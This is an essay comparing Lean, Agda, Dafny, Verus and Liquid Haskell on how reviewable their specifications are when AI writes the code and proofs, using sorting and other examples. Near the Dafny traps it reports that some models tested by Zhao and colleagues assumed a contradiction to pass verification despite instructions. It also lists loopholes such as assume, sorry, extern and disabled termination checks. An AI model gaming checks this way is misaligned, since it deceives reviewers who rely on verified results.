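# Whether humans can review the specifications that AI-generated code is checked against: dependent types versus refinement types

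## What a specification is and how code is checked against it

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a program does what its specification requires. A specification is a formal statement of what the program must do, precise enough for a machine to check code against it. Tests run a program on a few inputs, whereas a proof covers every input that the specification allows. Proofs took so much work to write that formal verification stayed rare for decades. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) cites seL4, a verified core for operating systems, whose 8,700 lines of C needed 200,000 lines of proof and 20 person-years.

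A language model can now write code and a proof together, and a checking program mechanically accepts or rejects the proof. If the proof is rejected, the model tries again. A person still has to judge the statement that was proved. F*, a verification language from Microsoft Research, Inria and other institutions, has a coding agent that drafts code and proofs for F* to check. The user picks the goal and reviews the specification because, according to the F* home page, "intent and assumptions still need human review". Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, written for the verification company Runtime Verification, also argue that the bottleneck has moved to specification and modelling because proofs have become easier to produce.

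### Intent, fidelity and weak contracts

Intent is what the people who want a program need it to do. It is usually unwritten, or written in ordinary language, which leaves gaps. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of a request to "remove duplicates" from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. One reader expects 1, 2, 3, 4, with a single copy of each number, while another expects 1, 3, 4, with the 2 removed entirely because it occurred twice. A formal specification has to describe one of these results, and it may describe the wrong one.

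Fidelity is how well a specification captures the intent. *So You Want to Build a Mainstream Formally Verifiable Language* (Fedorin, 2026) calls it "entirely separate" from the program's adherence to the specification. A machine can check adherence because it has both the code and the specification, but it has no copy of the intent to check fidelity against. As Lahiri puts it, there is "no oracle for specification correctness other than the user".

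Many specifications take the form of a contract, which has two parts. A precondition is what a caller must make sure of before calling a function, and a postcondition is what the function guarantees when it returns. The tutorial for Dafny, a programming language with contracts built in, uses the absolute value of a number to show how a contract can verify and still miss the point. The following is a variant of its example, in which the keyword `ensures` introduces a postcondition:

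```
method AbsoluteValue(n: int) returns (r: int)
  ensures r >= 0
{
  r := 0;
}
```

The body ignores its input and always returns 0. Dafny correctly accepts the method because the postcondition requires only that the result be at least 0. The fault is in the postcondition, which is true of absolute values but also of many wrong results.

Suppose the author tries to repair it by adding that r equals n whenever n is at least 0. A method that always returns 0 now fails, but negative inputs can still give wrong results, such as 0 or 17 for −5. Adding that r equals −n whenever n is negative fixes this. A shorter, equivalent specification is that r is at least 0 and is either n or −n. The longer version repeats the body of an ordinary absolute-value function almost line by line, so for a function this small, a reviewer saves no effort by reading the specification instead of the code.

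A specification that verifies but rules out little or nothing is vacuous. Vacuity comes in degrees, and the contract above does exclude negative results. A specification is also vacuous if no input can satisfy its precondition, because any postcondition is then provable, as there is no call on which it could fail. Lahiri calls a specification sound if it admits every correct behaviour, and complete if it rejects the incorrect ones. "At least 0" is sound but badly incomplete. So was a Dafny specification that GPT-4 wrote for finding the elements two lists share. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists, without repeats, and expert reviewers labelled it "strong", even though the empty list satisfies it for any inputs.

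Verification sometimes reveals that a contract is too weak, but only when another part of the program depends on the missing property. Dafny checks each method separately and, at a call, relies only on the contract of the method called. If a programmer calls `AbsoluteValue(3)` and then asserts that the result is 3, Dafny reports an error under the weak contract, even if the method's body is correct.

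### Checking with an SMT solver

Dafny turns the code and its contract into logical formulas and passes them to an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, a program that automatically decides whether certain formulas can be satisfied. To establish that p implies q, the solver searches for values that make p true and q false. If there are none, the implication holds. For the method above, p is "r = 0" and q is "r ≥ 0", and no value of r makes p true and q false. With the repaired postcondition, q becomes "r ≥ 0, and r = n or r = −n". Verification then fails because n = 3 with r = 0 makes p true and q false.

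A solver checks refinement types in much the same way. A refinement type is an ordinary type narrowed by a logical condition on its values, such as `{v:Int | 0 <= v}`, the integers from 0 upwards. Liquid Haskell adds such types to the programming language Haskell. To check that a function returning 0 has this result type, the checker must show that every value equal to 0 is also at least 0, which is again an implication. *Refinement Types* (Jhala and Vazou, 2020) describes the approach as a type-based form of the assertions of classical program logic.

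Because of this similarity, people often group Liquid Haskell with Dafny and with Verus, a verifier for Rust. Strictly speaking, though, Dafny and Verus are contract verifiers. Their conditions mostly attach to functions, while a refinement is part of a type and applies wherever the type is used, for instance to every element of a list. (Dafny does have some types like this, such as `nat` for the natural numbers.) Here, "restricted specification" means a specification in either kind of language, as opposed to one in a full dependent type theory.

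They also differ in the logic they permit. Liquid Haskell's conditions are written in what UCSD Progsys' *Logic & SMT* describes as a restricted subset of Haskell. By default, this subset includes comparisons, linear arithmetic and logical connectives, but not quantifiers such as "for all" and "there exists". The resulting formulas are decidable, which means there is a procedure that always ends with a correct yes or no. Jhala and Vazou defend the restriction by arguing that whether a program is accepted should not depend on a particular solver's heuristics, and that a user whose program is rejected should have few possible causes to investigate.

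Dafny and Verus allow quantifiers, and so give up decidability. Bai, Hawblitzel and Lattuada (2025), in *Tunable Automation in Automated Program Verification*, explain that staying inside decidable logic often stops developers from describing a program in the most natural way. But without decidability, true statements can fail to verify. In one of their Verus examples, a precondition states that every entry of a sequence is even, and the programmer then asserts, in plain arithmetic, that the entry at index 3 is even. The assertion follows from the precondition, but the proof failed. The solver applies a "for all" statement only where it finds a matching pattern, known as a trigger, and the chosen trigger was an expression that did not occur in the assertion. The proof succeeded once the trigger was changed. Such errors are safe, since they block correct programs and do not let incorrect ones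 through, but they make failures hard to interpret. A Dafny user has to work out whether the code is wrong or the solver needs a hint.

Liquid Haskell's restriction is only a default. *Refinement Reflection* (Vazou, Tondwalkar and colleagues, 2017) added a way to copy a function's definition into its own type, so that conditions can mention the function and the solver can unfold it. Programmers can then express "for all" through function types and write proofs as ordinary Haskell functions, using case splits for proof by cases and recursion for induction. This extension lets them state and prove properties far beyond array bounds, so the claim that refinement types handle only simple properties has been out of date since 2017.

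### Checking with a kernel

A dependent type is a type that can mention values, written in a logic rich enough to state and prove general mathematics. *The Specification Spectrum*, an essay on the website of Imperial College London's computing department, gives the example of a matrix multiplication function whose type requires the number of columns in the first matrix to equal the number of rows in the second. The best-known languages with dependent types are Lean, Agda and Rocq (formerly Coq). They are also proof assistants, in which people or AI models write proofs for the machine to check.

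In these systems a statement is itself a type, and a proof of it is an expression that has that type. The same useless function passes in Lean:

```
def absoluteValue (n : Int) : Int := 0

theorem result_nonneg : ∀ n : Int, 0 ≤ absoluteValue n :=
  fun _ => Int.le_refl 0
```

The theorem states that the result is at least 0 for every integer n. The expression after `:=` is the proof, which applies the fact that 0 ≤ 0. Lean computes `absoluteValue n`, gets 0, and accepts the proof after confirming that it has the required type. A richer logic does not by itself prevent someone from stating a weak theorem.

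Lean accepts such a proof only if it passes the kernel, a small program that does nothing except check proofs. People rarely write long proofs in the raw form that the kernel reads. They use tactics, commands that build a proof step by step and can be arbitrarily complex. According to the Lean reference manual, each tactic produces an expression for the kernel to check, so a bug in a tactic does not threaten the soundness of the system. The kernel also checks proofs written by AI models, so errors in them do not threaten soundness either. Agda has no separate kernel this small and relies on its whole type checker.

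F* combines the two methods. It has full dependent types and refinements, sends most proof obligations to the SMT solver Z3, and also provides tactics and proof by computation. *A Capsule Summary of F\** describes its dependent types as about as expressive as those of Lean, Agda or Coq.

### Four differences under one label

The phrase "dependent versus refinement types" conflates four things: how much the logic can express, where the specification appears relative to the code, who finds the proof, and what must be trusted. The table covers all but the specification's placement, which depends more on the author than on the language.

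| Language | Kind | What conditions can express | Who or what finds the proof | What a proof asks people to trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liquid Haskell | Refinement types | Decidable conditions by default, far more with reflection | SMT solver, plus proofs in Haskell | The checker and the solver |
| Dafny | Contracts | Conditions with quantifiers | SMT solver, plus hints | The verifier, the solver and many built-in axioms |
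| Verus | Contracts | Conditions with quantifiers | SMT solver, plus hints | The verifier, the solver and fewer axioms |
| F* | Dependent types and refinements | Nearly all mathematics | SMT solver, computation and tactics | F* and Z3 |
| Lean, Agda, Rocq | Dependent types | Nearly all mathematics | A person or an AI model, with varying automation | The kernel or type checker |

A contract is written in its function's declaration, where a reviewer will see it. A Lean author can similarly put a requirement in the function's type, or can write an ordinary function and prove theorems about it in another file. In the second case, the reviewer has to find the theorems and notice which ones are missing. But Verus also permits separate theorems. Bai and colleagues show a theorem that no even number above 2 is prime, which is not attached to any executable function.

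The main practical argument for SMT solvers used to be that they saved people a lot of work in searching for proofs. That matters much less to a reviewer once an AI model supplies the proof or the hints. F* also combines a rich logic with an automatic solver, so preferring one kind of proof search does not commit anyone to one kind of specification.

A kernel's clearest advantage is that it leaves less to trust. The trusted base is everything that must be correct for a proof to mean what it seems to mean, but that the proof itself does not check. The Verus developers do not currently plan to verify their verifier or the Rust compiler. Dafny takes the properties of sequences, sets and maps as axioms. Bai and colleagues note that Verus proves many of the same facts and so assumes fewer. A Lean proof's trusted base is little more than the kernel, but anyone who runs the compiled program must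 also trust the compiler.

Kleppmann thought it virtually impossible to sneak an invalid proof past such a checker. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a conjecture about whole numbers, and Lean's kernel accepted it. De Moura (2026) traced this in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* to a programming mistake in the kernel rather than a flaw in Lean's theory, and his team had a fix ready an hour after the bug was reported. An outdated version of an independent checker had also accepted the proof, because of an unrelated bug. By October Lean shipped with four additional kernels, which de Moura (2026) announced in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*. Under Breitner's heavy supervision, Anthropic's Claude wrote one of them and proved it consistent. Breitner (2026) reports in *Riemann con leche* that he has not yet seen an AI agent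 try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone told it to.

Better kernels do not improve fidelity, since all of them would accept the theorem about the function that always returns 0. In the Lean manual's procedure for high-risk cases, a person therefore writes the theorem statement in a trusted environment, and a tool called comparator checks the submitted proof against it. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) similarly warns that readers of AI-generated Lean code need to run some tests before they rely on the claim in the article's title.

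Of the four differences, the logic and the placement of the specification affect a human reader most directly. Readability is hard to settle by argument alone, but experiments can measure how likely a reader is to notice that a specification is wrong and how long the review takes. The test needs wrong specifications because a reader who approves everything would score perfectly on correct ones. Time matters because a review that takes longer than reading the code defeats its purpose. Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, found that 86 programmers judged correct postconditions with 74% accuracy and incorrect ones with 49%, in sessions of 45 to 60 minutes for ten items. Those postconditions were in Python, which has neither refinement types nor dependent types. A comparison of the two styles would need the same requirement,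 with the same mistake, written in both.

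## One requirement written in each style

"Sort this list" is a good test case because almost everyone agrees on what it means, yet a formal version can go wrong in several ways. A note on Tufts University's website, *what is a sorting function*, quotes a standard textbook's definition, which has two requirements. No number in the output may be larger than the one after it, and the output must contain the same elements as the input, each the same number of times.

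The second requirement is easy to weaken by accident. Here are three postconditions and the outputs that each accepts for the input [3, 3, 1]:

| Postcondition | Accepted outputs |
|---|---|
| In order | [1, 3, 3], but also [], [7] and every other ordered list |
| In order, same set of elements, same length | [1, 3, 3] and [1, 1, 3] |
| In order, each element the same number of times | [1, 3, 3] only |

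The middle postcondition accepts [1, 1, 3] because a set ignores repetition. The input and output both contain only the elements 1 and 3, and both have three entries. Mathlib, the main mathematical library for Lean, has separate theorems that its insertion sort keeps the same members, keeps the length, and outputs a permutation of its input. A reviewer who saw only the first two, along with a proof that the output is sorted, could easily mistake them for a full specification.

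For integers, the last postcondition allows only one output for each input. Mathlib includes a proof that two ordered lists are equal if one is a permutation of the other, provided no two different values are each "at most" the other. Bank customers sorted by balance don't meet that condition because two customers can have the same balance, and the postcondition then allows them in either order. If tied customers should keep their original order, the specification needs another clause.

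### A Liquid Haskell type

This version adapts *ListSort*, an example from an older release of LiquidHaskell. The current manual, *Writing Specifications*, still defines sorted lists the same way.

```
import qualified Language.Haskell.Liquid.Bag as B

{-@ type Ascending = [Int]<{\earlier later -> earlier <= later}> @-}

{-@ measure counts @-}
counts :: Ord a => [a] -> B.Bag a
counts []     = B.empty
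counts (y:ys) = B.put y (counts ys)

{-@ sortList :: xs:[Int] -> {ys:Ascending | counts ys == counts xs} @-}
```

Haskell treats anything between `{-@` and `@-}` as a comment, but Liquid Haskell reads it. The first annotation makes `Ascending` a name for integer lists (`[Int]`) that meet the condition in angle brackets. The backslash introduces two variables, and the condition after the arrow must hold between each element and every later one. Liquid Haskell's default logic has no "for all", so the list type applies the condition to every such pair.

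The word `measure` lets conditions use the Haskell function `counts`, which turns a list into a bag. A bag, or multiset, records how often each element occurs, but not the order. The empty list `[]` gives an empty bag. For a list with first element `y` and remainder `ys`, `B.put` adds one copy of `y` to the bag for `ys`. `Ord a` means the elements can be of any type `a` that has an ordering.

The last annotation is the specification. The `::` means "has the type", `xs:[Int]` names the input, and the arrow separates input from result. The part in braces means "an ascending list `ys` such that `ys` and `xs` have equal bags". LiquidHaskell's test file *BagTest* confirms that a bag built from x, x and x + 1 contains two copies of x.

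The manual also has an example measure, `listElts`, which collects a list's elements into a set. If the type used `listElts` and the length function `len` in place of `counts`, it would accept [1, 1, 3].

### A Dafny contract

```
predicate Ascending(s: seq<int>) {
  forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |s| ==> s[i] <= s[j]
}

method SortList(xs: seq<int>) returns (ys: seq<int>)
  ensures Ascending(ys)
  ensures multiset(ys) == multiset(xs)
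```

A `predicate` is a function that returns true or false. `seq<int>` is a sequence of integers, `|s|` is its length, and `s[i]` is the entry at index `i`, counting from 0. The double colon separates the variables from the statement about them, and `==>` means "implies". The predicate is true if, for every pair of valid positions, the earlier entry is at most the later one. Multisets are built into Dafny, so the file needs no counterpart to `counts`.

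Programs often sort an array in place, and the contract then has to compare the array before and after the call. Its second postcondition becomes `multiset(a[..]) == multiset(old(a[..]))`, where `a[..]` is the array's contents and `old(a[..])` is their value when the method was called. If the author forgets `old`, the line compares the final array with itself and is always true. Only the ordering clause then constrains the result, so a method that fills the array with zeros passes.

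A Verus contract looks much the same. *ALGOVERI* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) contains matching specifications of 77 textbook algorithms in Dafny, Verus and Lean. Its sortedness predicates for Dafny and Verus are almost identical, except that Dafny's `int` has no size limit, while the Verus version uses Rust's 32-bit integers. Both contain trigger annotations, which do not change the meaning.

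### A Lean theorem about an ordinary function

```
def sortList (xs : List Int) : List Int := ...

theorem sortList_correct (xs : List Int) :
    (sortList xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) ∧ (sortList xs).Perm xs := ...
```

The dots after `:=` stand for the code and the proof. The function takes a list of integers and returns a list of integers, and its type does not require the output to be sorted. That requirement is in the theorem, which covers every list `xs`. `∧` means "and". The two raised dots in `(· ≤ ·)` are places for arguments, so the expression is the relation "at most". `Pairwise` holds if each element has that relation to every later one.

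`Perm` means "is a permutation of", and Lean defines it by four rules. The empty list is a permutation of itself. If two lists are permutations of each other, they remain so when the same element is added to the front of both. Swapping the first two elements of a list gives a permutation of it. If one list is a permutation of a second, and the second of a third, then the first is a permutation of the third. The rules don't involve counting, but *Insertion Sort With Bags*, a chapter of the Rocq textbook Software Foundations, shows that two lists are permutations of each other exactly when their multisets are equal, meaning that each element occurs the same number of times in both.

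The same requirement can look different elsewhere in Lean. Mathlib defines the predicate `SortedLE` by treating the list as an increasing function of its index, and proves that it agrees with `Pairwise`. Cslib, a Lean library for computer science, uses a predicate `IsSorted` to state that its merge sort is correct, and the merge sort function returns a count of comparisons along with the list. A reviewer who knows one form still has to look up the others.

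### An Agda type whose values are sorted lists

```
data Ascending : ℕ → Set where
  empty : {low : ℕ} → Ascending low
  cons  : {low : ℕ} (x : ℕ) → low ≤ x → Ascending x → Ascending low

sortList : List ℕ → Ascending 0
```

`ℕ` is the type of natural numbers, and `Set` is Agda's name for the type of ordinary types. The first line declares one type for each natural number, such as `Ascending 0` and `Ascending 1`. The number is a lower bound on the elements. Curly brackets mark arguments that Agda fills in automatically.

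There are only two ways to build a value of this type. `empty` is an empty list with any lower bound. `cons` takes a number `x`, a proof that `low ≤ x`, and an ascending list whose lower bound is `x`. To put 3 in front of a list that starts with 1, a programmer would need a proof that 3 ≤ 1, and none exists.

Readers can misjudge this definition. The blog post *Agda Exercise* uses a type of the same form. A commenter objected that the type guaranteed only a lower bound, so unordered lists would fit it. The author replied that if a list begins with 3, its tail must have the lower bound 3, not 0. The commenter had missed that the bound changes from one element to the next.

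More seriously, the type of `sortList` does not connect the output to the input, so `sortList xs = empty` satisfies it. In *Lecture 19*, Morris teaches a merge sort with this type, which establishes only that the output is in order. Morris also points out that 0 works as a default bound only because it is the smallest natural number, so the type would not work for integers.

Alexandru, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Correct Sorting in Cubical Agda*, closed the gap by adding the contents to the type. With simpler names, their type for a sorting function looks like this:

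```
sortList : {g : Multiset} → ListOf g → AscendingOf g
```

`ListOf g` is the type of lists whose elements make up the multiset `g`, and `AscendingOf g` is the type of ordered lists with those elements. Because `g` appears on both sides, the function cannot lose or add elements. The line is short, but a reader has to understand three more definitions before trusting it. One is a multiset type that uses a feature of Agda's cubical variant to make two lists equal when they differ only in order.

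### Proofs built into the type or stated separately

Alexandru and colleagues call a specification intrinsic if the program's type expresses it, and extrinsic if it is a separate statement about an ordinary program. The Agda versions above are intrinsic and the Lean version is extrinsic, but each language allows both styles. The Agda standard library's *Data.List.Sort.Base* defines a sorting algorithm as a function on plain lists, with sortedness and permutation as separate relations. In Lean, Zhao and colleagues' linear search has a helper function whose return type contains the full postcondition, while the main function returns a plain number and is specified by a separate theorem.

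Intrinsic types can save the proof writer work. Extrinsic predicates tend to repeat the structure of the data, and the proofs repeat the structure of the program, so Alexandru and colleagues argue that the intrinsic style may avoid some duplication. But they admit that encoding a specification in a type can be difficult. Ordering fits naturally into a list type because it is a property of the output alone, but keeping the same elements is a relation between the output and the input, and they needed an indexed type to express it.

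The extrinsic style helps a reviewer because requirements can be added one at a time. If `sortList` should also keep tied elements in their original order, the author adds a theorem and leaves the function and the earlier theorem unchanged. In the intrinsic style, the author has to change the type and the code that uses it. Intrinsic lists are also awkward for the rest of a program, which usually uses plain ones, so Morris includes a function, `fog`, that discards the proofs. The resulting type no longer records that the list is sorted.

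A Liquid Haskell refinement is also intrinsic, but the program still handles ordinary lists because only the checker uses the condition. Dafny and Verus contracts fall in between because they are part of the method's declaration but not of the data's type.

### What a reviewer has to read

The statement is only part of the reading, because a wrong definition makes a correct-looking statement wrong.

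| Version | Statement | Definitions in the file | What comes from the language or its libraries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liquid Haskell | The type of `sortList` | `Ascending`, `counts` | Bags, and the meaning of the angle brackets |
| Dafny | Two `ensures` lines | `Ascending` | Sequences and multisets |
| Lean | One theorem | The type of `sortList` | `Pairwise`, `Perm`, and `≤` on integers |
| Agda, order only | The type of `sortList` | `Ascending` | `≤` on natural numbers |
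| Agda, order and contents | The type of `sortList` | `ListOf`, `AscendingOf` | Multisets, and "holds for all elements" |

For sorting, the first four versions take about the same effort to read, although the order-only Agda type covers just half the requirement. The Dafny version is probably the easiest for a working programmer because it uses familiar operators and built-in multisets. The Lean theorem is the shortest but depends the most on the library. Many people have already read the definitions in a large library, so those are safer than new ones, but only if the reviewer knows exactly what they mean.

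Names can also hide a requirement within a single file. LiquidHaskell's *MergeSort* gives its sort function the result type `OListBag a (bag xs)`. A reader has to unfold this into an `OList` with a given bag, then unfold `OList` into the condition in angle brackets.

As problems get harder, helper definitions make up more of the specification. One of Zhao and colleagues' tasks is maximum flow, which asks how much can pass through a network of pipes with limited capacities. The Dafny postcondition is a single statement that some maximal flow has the value the method returned. The full contract needs 15 helper functions and predicates, which define the capacity limits, the sums of flow into and out of each node, and what makes a flow maximal. The Lean version needs about a dozen. In both languages, a reviewer mostly reads these definitions, and their content is nearly the same.

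### Traps in Lean

Subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero in Lean, so 5 − 8 = 0. The following specification of a bank withdrawal looks harmless:

```
def withdraw (balance amount : Nat) : Nat := balance - amount

theorem withdraw_spec (balance amount : Nat) :
    withdraw balance amount = balance - amount := rfl
```

`Nat` is the type of natural numbers, and `rfl` proves that two sides are equal by definition. Subtraction on `Nat` stops at 0, so a customer with a balance of 5 can withdraw 8 and have a new balance of 0. The theorem holds even though the bank has lost 3. A second theorem that the balance never goes below zero would not help, because no natural number is below zero.

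Rewriting the requirement as an addition reveals the problem. "The new balance plus the amount equals the old balance" is false in this case, since 0 + 8 is not 5. To prove it, the author has to add the hypothesis `amount ≤ balance`, which raises the question of what should happen when the amount exceeds the balance. In Dafny, 5 − 8 is −3, so it rejects the direct translation of the original function and reports that the result may not fit the type `nat`. Agda's library also cuts subtraction off at zero but writes it with a different symbol, `∸`, so the reader at least has some warning.

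Division has a similar trap, since 7 / 0 = 0 in Lean. Suppose a function splits a total among some people by computing `total / people`, and its specification requires that the shares never add up to more than the total. With zero people, the computed share is 0, the shares add up to 0, and the specification holds. Dafny rejects a specification that divides by `people` until the author rules out zero.

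Lookups can also return made-up values. Zhao and colleagues' Lean specifications use `seq.getD i 0`, which returns 0 if `i` is outside the array, to avoid having to prove that the index is valid. Lean's strict lookup, `seq[i]`, requires that proof. Their precondition for a sorted array compares entries only where `j < seq.size`. Without that bound, every entry would also have to be at most 0, the value returned past the end of the array, so the precondition would exclude any array with a positive number. The theorem would then guarantee nothing about [1, 2, 3].

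This trap can occur in both families, but not in every tool. Verus specifications also allow an out-of-range lookup, whose value is unknown. Zhao and colleagues' Dafny function for summing the flow out of a node checks that its indices are in range, because Dafny requires it. Their Verus version has no such checks.

Lean also lets parts of a statement stay off the page. The meaning of `≤` depends on the type of the things compared, and Lean finds it by looking up an instance, a declaration that may be in another file:

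```
structure Customer where
  balance : Int

instance : LE Customer := ⟨fun _ _ => True⟩
```

The last line makes every customer "at most" every other. Any list of customers now satisfies `Pairwise (· ≤ ·)`, though the text of the sorting theorem hasn't changed. Mathlib's `SortedLE` requires a preorder, and this relation qualifies. Cslib's theorem requires a linear order, which rules this relation out, but the theorem would still accept an order that runs from largest to smallest.

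Default arguments and notation can mislead in the same way. According to Lean's *Init.Data.List.Sort.Basic*, the function that merges two lists takes the comparison as an argument and uses `≤` if the caller omits it. A file can also define its own notation, so a word such as `Sorted` might stand for a condition that is always true.

Other traps concern the proof or the code that runs. `sorry` stands in for a missing proof, and an `axiom` adds an unproved assumption. `#print axioms` reveals both, but it does not reveal `implemented_by`, which makes the compiler run a different function from the one in the theorem, without a proof that they agree. Lean's own library also replaces its merge function with a faster one when the program runs, but with a proof that the two are equivalent.

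### Traps in Dafny

A precondition that is too strong can make a hard problem trivial. Suppose someone adds `requires Ascending(xs)` to `SortList`, perhaps after confusing `requires` with `ensures`. The body `ys := xs` now verifies, because the method only has to sort lists that are already sorted. Both postconditions are still correct, and a reviewer who reads only those will approve the contract.

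Suppose the author also wants to skip unnecessary work and so requires the first element to be larger than the last. No list meets both conditions, so the contract is vacuous and even a body that returns [7] passes verification. Dafny code that calls the method will fail to verify, since no caller can meet the preconditions. But if the only callers are ordinary C# or Java programs, where Dafny does not check preconditions, there is no warning.

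Dafny also allows assumptions. A line such as `assume Ascending(ys);` makes the verifier treat the statement as true from that point on. `assume false;` goes further and makes everything after it provable. The attribute `{:axiom}` marks a lemma or method whose contract Dafny takes on trust, and `{:extern}` marks one whose code is in another language:

```
method {:extern} SortList(xs: seq<int>) returns (ys: seq<int>)
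  ensures Ascending(ys)
  ensures multiset(ys) == multiset(xs)
```

The specification is correct, but Dafny has not checked the code against it. Zhao and colleagues told the models they tested not to use these features, but some still assumed a contradiction to pass. `dafny audit` lists many such assumptions, so a reviewer does not have to search for them by eye.

### Traps in Liquid Haskell

One extra word makes Liquid Haskell trust a type without checking it:

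```
{-@ assume sortList :: xs:[Int] -> {ys:Ascending | counts ys == counts xs} @-}
sortList :: [Int] -> [Int]
sortList xs = []
```

Every caller may now rely on a sorted result with the right elements, even though the function returns an empty list. Programmers need `assume` for library code that they cannot annotate. Such assumptions may also be in a different file, where a reviewer who reads only the program will not see them. When a program imports a module from another package, Liquid Haskell looks for a companion module whose name ends in `_LHAssumptions` and loads the types it finds there, but the program itself contains only the import. Hackage's *liquidhaskell* page lists companions for lists, sets, strings and other standard modules.

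A disabled termination check is a less obvious problem. The annotation `{-@ lazy sortList @-}` turns off the check for one function. The definition `sortList xs = sortList xs` then satisfies the full sorting type, because the type only constrains returned values and this function never returns.

In Haskell, a function that never returns can make the checker accept false claims in other code. Such a function can have the result type `{v:Int | false}`, which no value satisfies. When the solver checks code that mentions the result, it assumes "false", and from that it can prove anything. The LiquidHaskell documentation uses this to prove 0 == 1. Because Haskell is lazy, computing a value only when it is needed, the program skips the endless call and goes on to the false claim. LiquidHaskell therefore checks termination by default.

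A reviewer cannot always find these switches in the source file. According to LiquidHaskell's *Options and Pragmas*, options such as `--no-termination` can also be set in the build configuration or an environment variable. The `ignore` annotation disables checking for a single function. An older mechanism attaches an unchecked "invariant" to a data type everywhere, and the manual warns against it because it is unsound.

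### Traps that both families share

Both families have words for skipping a proof, such as `sorry`, `assume` and `admit`. Tools can find most of these words, so they are manageable as long as someone runs the tools.

Misleading names are harder to deal with. In Liquid Haskell, a type alias in the current file silently replaces an imported one with the same name. If a file contains `{-@ type SortedList a = [a] @-}`, every type in it that mentions `SortedList` looks right but guarantees nothing about order. A Dafny predicate called `Ascending` could also check an empty range of indices, and so be true of every sequence. In Lean, instances and notation add to the risk. Haskell has instances too, and a Liquid Haskell sort for any type with an `Ord` instance depends on how someone wrote that instance, which is why the version above uses `Int`.

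A Lean specification can also have an overly strong precondition, because a theorem's hypotheses act as preconditions. If `sortList_correct` assumed `xs.Pairwise (· ≤ ·)`, it would be as useless as the Dafny contract with `requires Ascending(xs)`.

Omissions are the hardest errors to see, since every line of a specification can be right. In an earlier benchmark, Zhao and colleagues found a Dafny contract for the longest increasing subsequence, the longest run of growing values that one can pick from a list in order. The contract required only that the answer lie between 0 and the length of the list, so a program that always returns 0 passes. The benchmark's Lean version of the problem did require the longest subsequence. The difference came from how people had written the two specifications, since Zhao and colleagues expressed the full requirement in Dafny without trouble.

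One defence is to keep a list of wrong outputs and check that the specification rejects them. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) does this for 189 Lean tasks. In its example, a function removes one element from an array, and the postcondition has three clauses covering the new length, the elements before the removed one, and the elements after it. For each clause, the list includes a wrong output that only that clause rejects. For sorting, [1, 1, 3] is a similar test, because it passes every check except the one that counts repetitions. On some of their hardest tasks, Zhao and colleagues instead drop one clause at a time and prove that the weakened specification allows an unwanted behaviour.

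A very slow sort satisfies all the sorting specifications above, and so does one that copies the list into a log file, if the language permits it. A specification can cover running time if the function counts its comparisons, as Cslib's merge sort does.

### Properties that suit one style better

Array bounds suit refinement types very well. The type `{i:Int | 0 <= i && i < len xs}` describes the valid positions in a list, and the solver usually proves that an index has this type without help. A precondition does the same in Dafny or Verus. Lean can express this just as briefly and often proves it automatically too, so refinement types are only more convenient here.

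Objects that change over time favour contracts. A file has to be open before a program reads it, and a Dafny contract can state this next to the method:

```
method Close()
  requires isOpen
  modifies this
  ensures !isOpen
```

`this` is the object itself, `modifies` lists what the method may change, and `!` means "not". Lean functions do not change objects in this way, so an author has to either represent the file's state as a value that each function receives and returns, or use a logic for stateful programs on top of Lean. The reviewer then has to understand that representation or logic as well. Liquid Haskell has the same difficulty because Haskell functions do not normally modify data either.

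Statements about two runs of a program favour Lean and Agda. An example is that a secret must not affect what the public sees, so two runs with different secrets and the same public input must give the same public output. In Lean this is a single line:

```
theorem no_leak (s₁ s₂ : Secret) (p : Public) : run s₁ p = run s₂ p := ...
```

An ordinary contract describes one call, so it cannot compare two runs. A Dafny author can state the property in a separate lemma if `run` is a pure function, one that only computes a result from its inputs. For a method that changes objects, the author generally has to write an extra program that performs both runs. Liquid Haskell can prove such statements about pure functions through reflection. It also has experimental "relational" types for comparing two expressions, but checking those types first erases conditions in angle brackets, including those on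 lists, so it would lose the ordering part of `Ascending`.

Protocol requirements are even less like a contract on one function. A statement such as "two servers never commit different values" must hold for every possible order of messages, even when some are lost. A Lean author defines the states of the whole system and the steps between them, then proves a theorem about every state the system can reach. People have also verified protocols in Dafny by writing the same kind of model, with quantifiers over states. In both languages, the reviewer then reads mostly mathematics about the model.

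| Property | Liquid Haskell | Dafny and Verus | Lean and Agda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index within bounds | Short type | Short precondition | Short hypothesis |
| Sorted, same elements | Type plus a measure | Two postconditions | Theorem or indexed type |
| File open before reading | Needs a model of state | Short precondition | Needs a model of state |
| Two runs agree | Pure functions, with reflection | Lemma for pure functions, extra program otherwise | Direct theorem |
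| Whole protocol | Possible but cumbersome | Separate model and proofs | Separate model and proofs |

Contract verifiers such as Dafny and Verus are closer to Lean in what they can express than their usual grouping with refinement types suggests. All 77 of Zhao and colleagues' algorithms have specifications with the same meaning in Dafny, Verus and Lean. One of them is maximum flow, where the result must be at least as good as every other possible flow. Liquid Haskell's default logic cannot express "every other possible flow". To make the versions match, Zhao and colleagues accepted Lean specifications that an experienced Lean user might have written differently, so the Lean versions may be harder to read than necessary.

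## The case for refinement types and contracts

People who prefer restricted specifications argue that these save work, and do not usually claim that Lean is unable to express what they need. They make two arguments. The first is that a solver finds most proofs by itself, so verifying a program takes less work. The second is that the specifications are simpler, so a person can review them more easily. The two arguments need separating because AI has reduced the work of proof far more than the work of review.

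In *Full-stack verification is the new trend* (November 2026), the programming-languages researcher Alcides Fonseca argues for liquid types, which are refinement types whose conditions stay within a logic that an SMT solver can decide. Liquid Haskell is the most mature implementation. Fonseca calls liquid types his "sweet spot" because they can express useful properties, such as that a program never calls `read()` after `close()`, and the solver handles the proofs. He has a professional interest in the approach, since he helped design a version of liquid types for Java and is developing his own verification language, aeon.

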